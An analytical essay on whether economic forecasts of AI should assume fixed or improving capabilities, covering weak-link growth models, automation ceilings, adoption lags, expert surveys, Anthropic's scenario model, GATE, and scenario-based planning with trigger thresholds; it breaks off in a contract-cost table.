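Electric motors could power factories in 1882, and computers could simplify many tasks in the 1950s, but decades passed before either affected the productivity statistics. Verschuere and Cameron, of the trading firm Liminal Capital, explain the delay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors before output rose, and in the 1990s firms had to redesign their work around computers.

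Computers also improved enormously without making growth any faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if they had known how cheap computing would become. They might well have expected most workers to become obsolete. But growth stayed at about 2% a year, so a perfect forecast of capability could have made the economic forecast worse.

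This is a strong argument against assuming growth will rise in proportion to AI's abilities. It is a weaker argument for assuming AI will stay the same, because that steady growth already included the effects of better computers.

### Weak links

Jones explains the steady growth with an idea called weak links. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber O-ring seal became brittle in the cold and leaked. Better engines would not have saved it. Similarly, a company whose AI writes software instantly still has to wait for someone to decide what to build and for customers to accept it.

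Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose that machines could do some of the economy's tasks in unlimited amounts, and that those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP. Total output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, so unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce a limited total. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table shows the rise in GDP for that value and two higher ones.

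| Tasks done in unlimited amounts | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work, taken as half of paid work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

At σ = 0.3, even perfect software would raise GDP by less than 1%. A forecaster who accepts that value has little reason to care whether next year's model writes code twice as well. But the result for cognitive work ranges from a 19% increase in GDP to more than a tripling, so the argument depends heavily on σ, which economists can't observe directly.

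Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is also evidence against assuming a fixed list of tasks. They calculated that if US businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, about 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even if those machines had improved as quickly as they really did. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, which a forecast leaves out when it keeps the 2023 task ratings.

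The 87% is a preliminary estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". The estimate also covers 73 years, and keeping the list of tasks fixed matters less over ten years.

Their projections also depend on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The second case is extreme, since growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. But both cases contain the same weak links and differ mainly in the assumed pace of technical progress.

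Critics think even the faster case is too cautious. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that new ideas in the model help with all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests treating AI as a growing supply of digital workers, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Neither critic has built an alternative model, and Coey admits that suggesting changes is much easier than making them work.

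### Ceilings on automation

Verschuere and Cameron estimate that AI can complete 12% of the work in construction from start to finish, 68% in information, technology and finance, and 75% in customer service. They say these shares do not rise as models improve, because the remaining work is physical, regulated or dependent on relationships. For example, a radiologist's software can flag an anomaly, but the radiologist still makes the final diagnosis, takes legal responsibility and talks to the patient.

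They combine the ceilings with Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 paper about parallel computing. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the rule for the limit: if a fraction *f* of the work can't go any faster, the whole job can speed up by at most 1/*f*. When AI does the rest of the work *k* times as fast, the speedup is:

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

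| Industry | Work AI can't speed up | Rest done twice as fast | Rest done ten times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 88% | 1.06 times | 1.12 times | 1.14 times |
| Customer service | 25% | 1.6 times | 3.1 times | 4 times |

In construction, better software makes almost no difference. In customer service, a model that works ten times as fast as people achieves roughly twice as much as one that works twice as fast as people, even though the ceiling stays at 75%. A fixed ceiling is therefore a reason to assume today's AI only in industries where AI can do little or has nearly reached the ceiling.

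The ceilings may also change. Robots could take over some physical work, and governments can change rules about who may sign off on a diagnosis. Verschuere and Cameron support their estimates by noting that the estimates match the exposure ratings by Eloundou's team. Those ratings are based on a language model from early 2023, so the match is weak evidence of what later models will be unable to do.

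A forecast can assume low ceilings and slow adoption and still be large. Verschuere and Cameron expect AI to add about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years, roughly 5% of GDP, and eventually to eliminate about 20 million jobs. They also calculate that the industries most exposed to AI are already 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022. That conflicts with the evidence in Luck's article, where AI use did not explain which industries had improved. Verschuere and Cameron disclose that they and their firm could profit if AI investments rise in value, which is a reason for caution about their large output figures but less of a reason to doubt their claim that better models matter little.

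### Slow institutions and fast models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compared AI with electricity and the internet.

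Yet they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they don't defend the assumption that AI will stay as it is. They also don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent, and ask whether computer simulations or different rules could speed up drug trials. If trials do speed up, better drug-discovery models will become more valuable, because more of the drugs they find will reach patients. A forecast for medicine therefore has to cover both the models and the rules.

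### Use is spreading, but productivity has barely responded

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any part of the business, so newer figures aren't comparable with the older ones. The share answering yes to this broader question rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

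Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

At the recent pace of about eight percentage points a year, half of US businesses will be using AI by late 2029, seven years after the release of ChatGPT. Electric motors and personal computers each took about 20 years. But a business counts as an AI user even if only one employee drafts a letter with a chatbot, which is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

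The effects are much harder to find. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. The rest reported increases and decreases in almost equal numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

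Official statistics don't show a surge either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years.

Verschuere and Cameron would expect this pattern. They distinguish deployment, when a firm gives its staff AI tools, from adoption, when people redesign their work to benefit from them, and they think deployment is far ahead. The figures fit equally well with the explanation that AI has not been reliable enough to justify redesigning much work around it. Better models will help only slowly if reorganisation is the obstacle, but they could bring gains soon after release if the obstacle is reliability. National statistics can't show which explanation is right.

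### When a lag makes today's AI the right assumption

Suppose every business takes *L* years to turn a new model into economic results. The effects at date *T* then reflect the models of *T* − *L*. This rule is an illustration, not an estimate. The table applies it to forecasts made in December 2026 to show how long the delay would have to be for today's AI to be the right input.

| Lag | Effects in December 2028 reflect AI from | Effects in December 2031 reflect AI from | Effects in December 2036 reflect AI from |
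|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | June 2028 | June 2031 | June 2036 |
| 2 years | December 2026 | December 2029 | December 2034 |
| 5 years | December 2023 | December 2026 | December 2031 |
| 10 years | December 2018 | December 2021 | December 2026 |

With a two-year lag, a two-year forecast should be based on today's models, but a ten-year forecast should be based on the models of 2034. With a five-year lag, a two-year forecast based on today's models would be too high, because businesses would still be adopting the models of 2023.

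A ten-year forecast can use today's AI only if the lag between a model's release and its economic effects is about ten years. That may be realistic for hospitals or small builders, but not for the whole economy, because it would mean that AI's effects in 2026 come from the models of 2016. Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, clearly has a much shorter lag. Acemoglu's forecast for 2034 relies on trials of tools from 2023 or earlier, so it would need a lag of at least 11 years.

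The rule also treats a late adopter as if it used an old model. But a factory owner who switched to electricity in 1920 presumably bought a motor made around 1920, not one from 1882, and a law firm that first adopts AI in 2028 will probably buy a model from 2028. Slow adoption reduces the number of firms that benefit, but it doesn't make their AI outdated.

### Replacing a model is quicker than adopting the first one

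A firm that already uses AI has done much of the slow work, such as connecting the software to its data, deciding who checks the results and training its staff. When a better model comes out, the firm may only have to test it and change a setting, though a bank that has to validate every new model would take longer. In METR's pilot study, people with the newer Claude model gained their 1.8-fold speedup within a single session, without reorganising anything.

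The lag probably returns when a new model can do a kind of work that the old one could not. Suppose an insurer uses AI to summarise claims. A better model will improve the summaries almost at once. If the model can also decide claims, the insurer has to change its staffing, its controls and perhaps its agreement with the regulator before using it that way. Savings on existing tasks can therefore come within months of a new model, while firms take years to give AI new tasks. A forecaster could reasonably use a different lag for each.

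Adoption depends on how good the models are. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, considers clusters of related tasks in which doing one makes a worker better at the others. Automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing, because workers still do some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more and makes full adoption worthwhile. So a series of better models could have almost no visible effect until one can do the last tasks in the cluster.

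A rough calculation compares the two forces over two years. If the share of businesses using AI keeps rising at its recent pace, it will go from 24.6% to about 41%, or 1.7 times as many. If task times fall by 8% a year, as in Merali's experiment, the 27% labour saving in Acemoglu's formula rises to 38%:

1 − 0.73 × 0.92² ≈ 0.38

The saving is then 1.4 times as large. Wider adoption contributes somewhat more than better models, but a forecast that leaves out better models still misses a substantial part of the change. The calculation leaves out new tasks, and including them would increase the contribution of better models. It also counts the businesses using AI, not how much work they do with it, which could grow faster or slower than the number of users.

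### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about its effects?

In 2025, Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that their disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and less over how quickly it would spread or how well it could replace human work. Karger and colleagues tested this with a survey and concluded the opposite.

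The final sample had 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. About 3% of the invited experts completed it, so those who did may not be typical. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers to correct for differences in experience and region.

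Respondents forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and estimated how likely each scenario was by the end of 2030. An ability counted as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance programmer |
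| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' forecast of yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

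The economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Karger and colleagues report similar figures for the other groups, from 55% among superforecasters to 62% among AI company staff and policy specialists. Yet the economists' overall growth forecast was only 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, close to the 2.4% average in the five years to 2025. Under rapid progress, they expected 3.5% a year by 2045–2049, about the same as in the 1990s boom, while the AI specialists expected 5.3%.

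Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting so little change. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

Even so, their forecasts depend on capability. Growth of 3.3% a year rather than 2.0% makes the economy about 6.5% larger after five years. The economists also expected adoption to rise with capability. In 2024, people used generative AI in about 3% of work hours. The economists expected that share to reach 8% in 2030 if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid, so a forecaster who treats adoption as separate from capability disagrees with them.

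### What the survey's variance shows

Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts, including the ranges they gave, and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. They then divided the variance into four parts. The table gives each part's share for GDP growth.

| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
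| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of yearly growth for 2030, and disagreement about AI's progress accounts for 0.3%. As standard deviations, these are about 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points. Both are small compared with the economists' individual uncertainty, because most of them were unsure how fast the economy would grow whatever happened to AI.

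The 0.3% probably understates disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid-progress scenario, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. As a result, their method counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about economic effects. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half of their probabilities running from 17% to 60%.

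This error can be estimated roughly. The economists expected 0.6 percentage points more growth under moderate progress than under slow progress. Given how widely their probabilities varied, disagreement over which scenario is likelier creates a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which accounts for 2% of the total variance. Moving that 2% from the larger kind of disagreement to the smaller lowers the ratio between them from over 50 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The survey's main conclusion still holds, but less strongly.

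Karger and colleagues discuss other limits of their survey. Each scenario describes progress in both software and robotics, so two people who assumed "rapid progress" may have imagined different AI. The written answers suggest that most respondents who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The survey also showed respondents a lot of historical data, which may have anchored their forecasts to past growth, and it may not have reached the people who expect the fastest progress.

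That last limit helps to reconcile Karger's survey with Cunningham's claim. The claim fits the published forecasts at the extremes, such as *GATE*'s and Acemoglu's in Cunningham's table, which assume very different AI. The economists Karger surveyed mostly expected something in between, and they were given a shared description of each scenario, so they had less to disagree about.

Neither result shows how much an error about capability would matter. If all the economists underestimated AI progress by the same amount, they would show no disagreement about it in the survey, but their forecasts could all be too low.

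### Late-2026 models and the survey's software scenarios

The survey closed in February 2026. In METR's November results, the best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours, meaning they complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week. The survey's slow scenario for 2030 required AI to complete only half of the freelance jobs that take a day. On METR's tasks, AI has passed that level four years early.

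The moderate scenario required AI to complete almost all five-day jobs, which today's models can't do. If new models reach an 80% success rate about nine months after reaching 50%, as METR's earlier results suggest, they will complete 80% of week-long tasks by autumn 2027. Completing almost all of them would take longer, but could still happen well before the end of 2030.

However, freelance work is harder than METR's tests because clients change their minds, describe the job badly and judge the result by their own taste. Faisal reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's real work. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 50% horizon would be about an hour and a half. By that measure, AI has not reached even the slow scenario's level for software.

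Matching people's reliability is probably the main obstacle. A client can't use a freelancer who delivers excellent work half the time and broken work the other half, unless the work is easy to check. Cost is probably a smaller problem, because a day of an experienced programmer's time costs hundreds of dollars and AI keeps getting cheaper. The scenarios also include robots, so which of them best describes 2030 won't depend only on progress in software.

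Evidence of faster progress might not change economists' growth forecasts much. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered similar questions in February 2026 and gave rapid progress a higher probability than the main survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. Part of the explanation is that, in the economists' own forecasts, moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises expected growth in 2025–2029 by only 0.13 percentage points a year.

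## What happens to a forecast when capabilities are allowed to grow?

A forecaster can test how much the assumption about capability matters by changing only that assumption. The scenario model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 suits this test because its equations and inputs are all published, and it has separate terms for what AI affects and how much people use it. Anthropic, whose institute produced the model, benefits if people expect AI to matter a great deal. Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, but nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, an Anthropic website where visitors can try their own inputs.

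The model multiplies the share of tasks affected (*m*), the share of instances of those tasks done with AI (*d*) and the logarithmic saving per use (*a*). It then uses labour's share of income, 0.6, to convert the product into an approximate gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected (*m*) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
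| Diffusion (*d*) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per use (*a*) | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| *m* × *d* × *a* | 0.004 to 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Yearly GDP growth | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The saving in mid-2026 is 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.45 in the extreme one because estimates from field trials and leading firms differ. Extra investment adds to the GDP gains. In the extreme scenario the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

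The 2030 values are assumptions. For *m*, Korinek and colleagues took the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of the range that Eloundou's team rated as feasible. So even in the extreme scenario, AI affects about as many tasks in 2030 as raters in 2023 thought it could with the right software. That scenario is extreme mostly because people use AI so widely and each use saves so much.

### Holding capability at its 2026 level

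Suppose that *d* grows as each scenario assumes, but *m* and *a* stay at their mid-2026 values. The product then falls from 0.012 to 0.0084 in the modest scenario, from 0.054 to 0.14 × 0.40 × 0.35 ≈ 0.020 in the substantial one, and from 0.24 to 0.038 in the extreme one. A forecaster who predicted adoption perfectly but held *m* and *a* fixed would miss 30% of the productivity gain in the modest scenario, 64% in the substantial one, and 84% in the extreme one.

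The model's formulas for an economy with full employment convert these products into GDP. With *m* and *a* frozen, GDP rises by about 1.1%, 3.7% and 8.3% in the three scenarios. With both growing, it rises by 1.6%, 8.9% and 43%. The published gains for the substantial and extreme scenarios, 8.3% and 32%, are lower because some workers who lose their jobs have not yet found new ones. Using the AI of mid-2026 as widely as the extreme scenario assumes would therefore raise GDP about as much as the substantial scenario does with *m* and *a* growing.

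Over one or two years the difference is smaller. In the model, *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves and *a* follows a straight line, so we can calculate the gain for earlier dates. The table gives the approximate TFP gain with capability growing, then with *m* and *a* frozen.

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 0.4%, 0.3% | 0.9%, 0.6% | 2.7%, 1.0% |
| Start of 2029 | 0.5%, 0.4% | 1.8%, 0.8% | 7.1%, 1.6% |
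| Start of 2030 | 0.7%, 0.5% | 3.2%, 1.2% | 14.4%, 2.3% |

In the substantial scenario, the difference at 12 months is 0.3 percentage points, which a national forecaster could reasonably ignore. At 24 months it is one percentage point, about as much as TFP normally grows in a year. In the extreme scenario, assuming that capabilities stay fixed is already a serious error at 12 months.

These comparisons probably overstate the effect of capability, because the starting value of *m*, 14%, measures use. It is based on the share of each occupation's working time that goes to tasks for which people made significant use of Claude in late 2025. Tasks where Claude only assisted count half. Freezing *m* therefore also removes any growth from people starting to use AI for tasks it could already do. If all the growth in *m* came from such new use, only *a* would measure improvement in AI. Freezing *a*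 alone leaves the modest scenario unchanged, lowers the substantial one from 0.054 to 0.042, and lowers the extreme one from 0.24 to 0.135. Better AI would then account for 22% of the gain in the substantial scenario, compared with 64% if all the growth in *m* came from better AI.

The calculation also has an error in the other direction. It lets *d* grow as before, but people would probably adopt AI more slowly if it stopped improving.

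The opposite test keeps diffusion at 10% and lets *m* and *a* grow. The product is 0.006 in the modest scenario, 0.0135 in the substantial one and 0.040 in the extreme one. Freezing diffusion lowers the forecast more than freezing capability in the modest and substantial scenarios, and about as much in the extreme one. This supports the economists who emphasise adoption, but it doesn't justify leaving capability out. In the substantial scenario, a forecaster who gets only one of the two right predicts between a quarter and two-fifths of the gain. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects fast progress that makes AI "really, really good", but he says it will enter the economy more slowly than people think.

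### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when they expected AI to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, how much people would use it, and how much time it would save. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into the model's inputs. The median values for 2030 were 0.44 for *m*, 0.40 for *d* and 0.44 for *a*, so the public expects AI to be more capable than in the substantial scenario but no more widely used.

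The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every part of the survey. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. Anthropic's website gives 10% for the typical respondent. Nobody in the survey forecast GDP directly, so these figures depend on the model as well as the answers.

The answers about capability also depended on how the question was asked. When people in office and professional jobs were asked about the eight tasks, their answers implied that AI would be able to do 71% of such work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, they put the share at 27%. Using 27% would lower *m* to about 0.17, below the value in the modest scenario. People may exaggerate how special their own jobs are, or they may know about parts of the work that a list of tasks leaves out. Other staff surveys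 about what AI will be able to do are likely to have the same problem.

### Doubts about the extreme scenario

Anthropic lists criticisms from reviewers that it hasn't yet addressed in the model. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up research. In the extreme scenario, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical work still slows research and its benefits take decades to build up.

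The model also leaves out demand. In *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) points out that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, which would make it harder for companies to sell everything AI helps them produce. This omission could matter a great deal at 11.9% unemployment.

Nolan also reports on an essay in which the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within ten years. Moll, one of the reviewers of Anthropic's model, thinks such growth would require five things. Automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and demand would have to be high enough to absorb all the extra output. The world would also have to avoid a major AI-related cyber incident, and AI would have to improve itself through automated research.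 He suspects that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own companies to the whole economy.

Moll has bet money on this view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't, and three people staked $60,000 that it will. If the winners collect the losers' stakes, the three break even on average if the probability of such growth is 20%. Growth in the extreme scenario would reach that threshold by 2030.

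### Korinek and Suh: tasks fall in order of complexity

Anton Korinek's earlier growth model has no term for adoption, so firms use AI for a task as soon as it is worthwhile. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tasks much smaller than those in O*NET and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs for each. Walking over uneven ground, though easy for people, takes far more computing than adding up a column of numbers. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time.

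The economic result depends on how many tasks lie at each level. In the business-as-usual scenario there are always harder tasks left, and the share that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, long-run growth is:

0.01 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.02, or 2% a year

So a forecaster can let capability grow exponentially for ever and still predict ordinary growth.

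In two other scenarios the list of tasks ends, because the human brain has limited computing power. Machines can do everything after 20 years in the baseline version and after five in the aggressive one. From then on, machines can build more machines without waiting for human workers, and growth settles at:

(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η* = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18, or 18% a year

Here *A* is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out. *ρ* is how much savers discount the future, and *η* is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a sharp rise later. The 18% therefore comes from ordinary assumptions about capital and saving. If *A* were 0.40, growth would be 13%.

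Wages collapse before full automation in both versions, after about three years in the aggressive one. In a fourth scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

Korinek and Suh give several reasons not to read these results as predictions. The periods of five and 20 years come from a range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The model leaves out the costs of moving workers and rebuilding firms, which they suggest adding. They show that if land or minerals account for 10% of production, growth eventually stops. A society might also keep some work for people, such as judging court cases, even if machines could do it.

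The bigger problem for forecasters is that nobody has measured how complex the economy's tasks are. The rule of thumb that each doubling of AI's time horizon halves the share of tasks it can't do is a guess about that complexity. If the time horizon doubles every six months, the rule implies that this share falls by 75% a year, compared with 1% in the business-as-usual scenario. Better measurements of AI models would not show which figure is closer to the truth.

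### GATE: computing power drives automation

In Korinek and Suh's model, AI improves at a rate that the forecaster chooses. In *GATE*, the economy pays for the improvement, in a loop:

1. Investment buys computer chips and research on better chips and algorithms. Together they provide "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. The computing power used for training determines which tasks AI can do. The computing power used to run AI determines how much of that work it does.
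3. Automation raises output.
4. Part of the extra output goes back into AI.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the world economy's growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. They had not expected such fast growth so long before full automation.

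With its default settings, *GATE* gives growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call results of this kind "far too aggressive to be plausible". The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the sum announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner would justify enormous spending. Investors actually spent far less. Potlogea and Ho suggest many possible explanations, including fear of regulation, and accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

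Part of the explanation is that a single planner in the model decides all investment for everyone's benefit and, by default, knows how AI will develop. Potlogea and Ho added three constraints that slow growth: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers cannot change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks. But they worry that anyone who keeps adding constraints may only be pushing the model towards the answer they want.

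Some critics object that *GATE* leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI, the robots needed for manual work and the market power of AI companies. Others think *GATE* is too cautious because it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should not be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

The share of tasks AI does is a poor guide to growth by itself. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% when people use AI for 30% of all task instances, while in *GATE* it exceeds 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. In a model described in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating only 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, but the model assumes that work only people can do never holds back the rest of the economy. A forecaster who allows capabilities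 to grow therefore also has to defend an assumption about bottlenecks.

### Which decisions depend on better AI?

A company or public agency has to work out which decisions in its plan would change if AI improved, but it doesn't have to choose between growth models to do so. One established method is assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army around 1990. Planners list their assumptions, identify those that could fail during the plan and whose failure would change it, and agree in advance on signs that an assumption is failing. The assumption that AI will stay as it is belongs on that list for almost any plan that runs for more than a year.

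The first step is to date the assumption about what AI can do, so that it can be checked later. A plan could say that in November 2026 a named model correctly handled 170 of 200 past claims at 40 cents each, rather than that "AI can handle simple claims". The model should be the one the organisation expects to buy, which may not be the best available. Nolan cites figures from Ramp, a company that processes business spending, showing that the most advanced models accounted for only 45% of its customers' AI use. The price also needs a date, because the average price of a given amount of AI text fell by 41% between March and September 2026.

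The next step is to write three cases, one in which nothing useful changes and one for each of the next two model generations. At the recent pace, one generation will arrive within 11 to 18 months. The table gives an invented example for an insurer planning for 2027 and 2028.

| Decision | No useful change | One generation ahead | Two generations ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put paper records into a database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
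| Contract for AI software | Two years | One year, renewable | One year, renewable |
| Staff who summarise claims | Replace everyone who leaves | Replace half of those who leave | Replace nobody |
| Staff who decide claims | Replace everyone who leaves | Replace everyone who leaves | Replace half of those who leave |

The insurer can start on the database now, because it is useful in every case. The insurer also has to decide on the contract now, because the contract would be hard to shorten later. Hiring can wait, because people leave gradually and the insurer can change its policy at any time. The size of the claims-deciding team changes only in the last case, so the insurer doesn't need to settle it in this budget.

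### Setting the trigger for a revision

England's Environment Agency plans for floods in this way. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, doesn't depend on a single forecast of sea level. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of flood defences, and reviews the plan regularly. If the water rises faster than expected, the agency can bring forward major works such as replacing the Thames Barrier. It has decades to react, whereas a company may have about a year between model generations, so checking indicators every quarter and after each major release would suit AI better.

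A good trigger names a measurement, a threshold and an action. The insurer could run each new model on the same 200 claims and, once a model gets 190 right at the current price or less, stop hiring replacements for summary writers who leave. Public measures can serve as a second signal. If METR's time horizon passed 1,000 hours before the end of 2027, progress would be faster than in almost any forecast based on recent trends, and the insurer should bring its next review forward. A new benchmark record alone should not change staffing, because models often do much worse on a company's own work than on benchmarks.

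Public bodies can decide in advance which policies to adopt if particular economic effects occur. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for different levels of unemployment. At 10%, the priority is more generous unemployment insurance, along with help for particular industries. At unprecedented levels, governments would need new taxes and lasting ways to replace people's incomes. Anthropic may help to cause the unemployment, but governments can use this structure without trusting the company's forecasts, because the measures depend on actual unemployment.

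The United States already has a law that works like this. Its Extended Benefits programme adds up to 13 weeks of payments in a state where the unemployment rate among insured workers reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The government doesn't have to predict AI progress, and the programme costs little if the job losses never come. But it starts only after people have lost their jobs, which is too late to begin some preparations. Many states found this in 2020, when old computer systems delayed payments. Replacing such systems early is useful in any recession, whether or not AI causes it.

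### The cost of preparing for progress that doesn't come

A rough calculation can show whether flexibility is worth the extra cost. Suppose the insurer can pay $1 million a year for a two-year software contract or $1.1 million a year for one-year contracts. If a much better product comes out during the first year, it will cost $600,000 for the second year.

| | Nothing better comes out | A better product comes out |
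|---|---|---|
| Two-year contract | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| One-year contracts | $2.2 million | $1.7 million |

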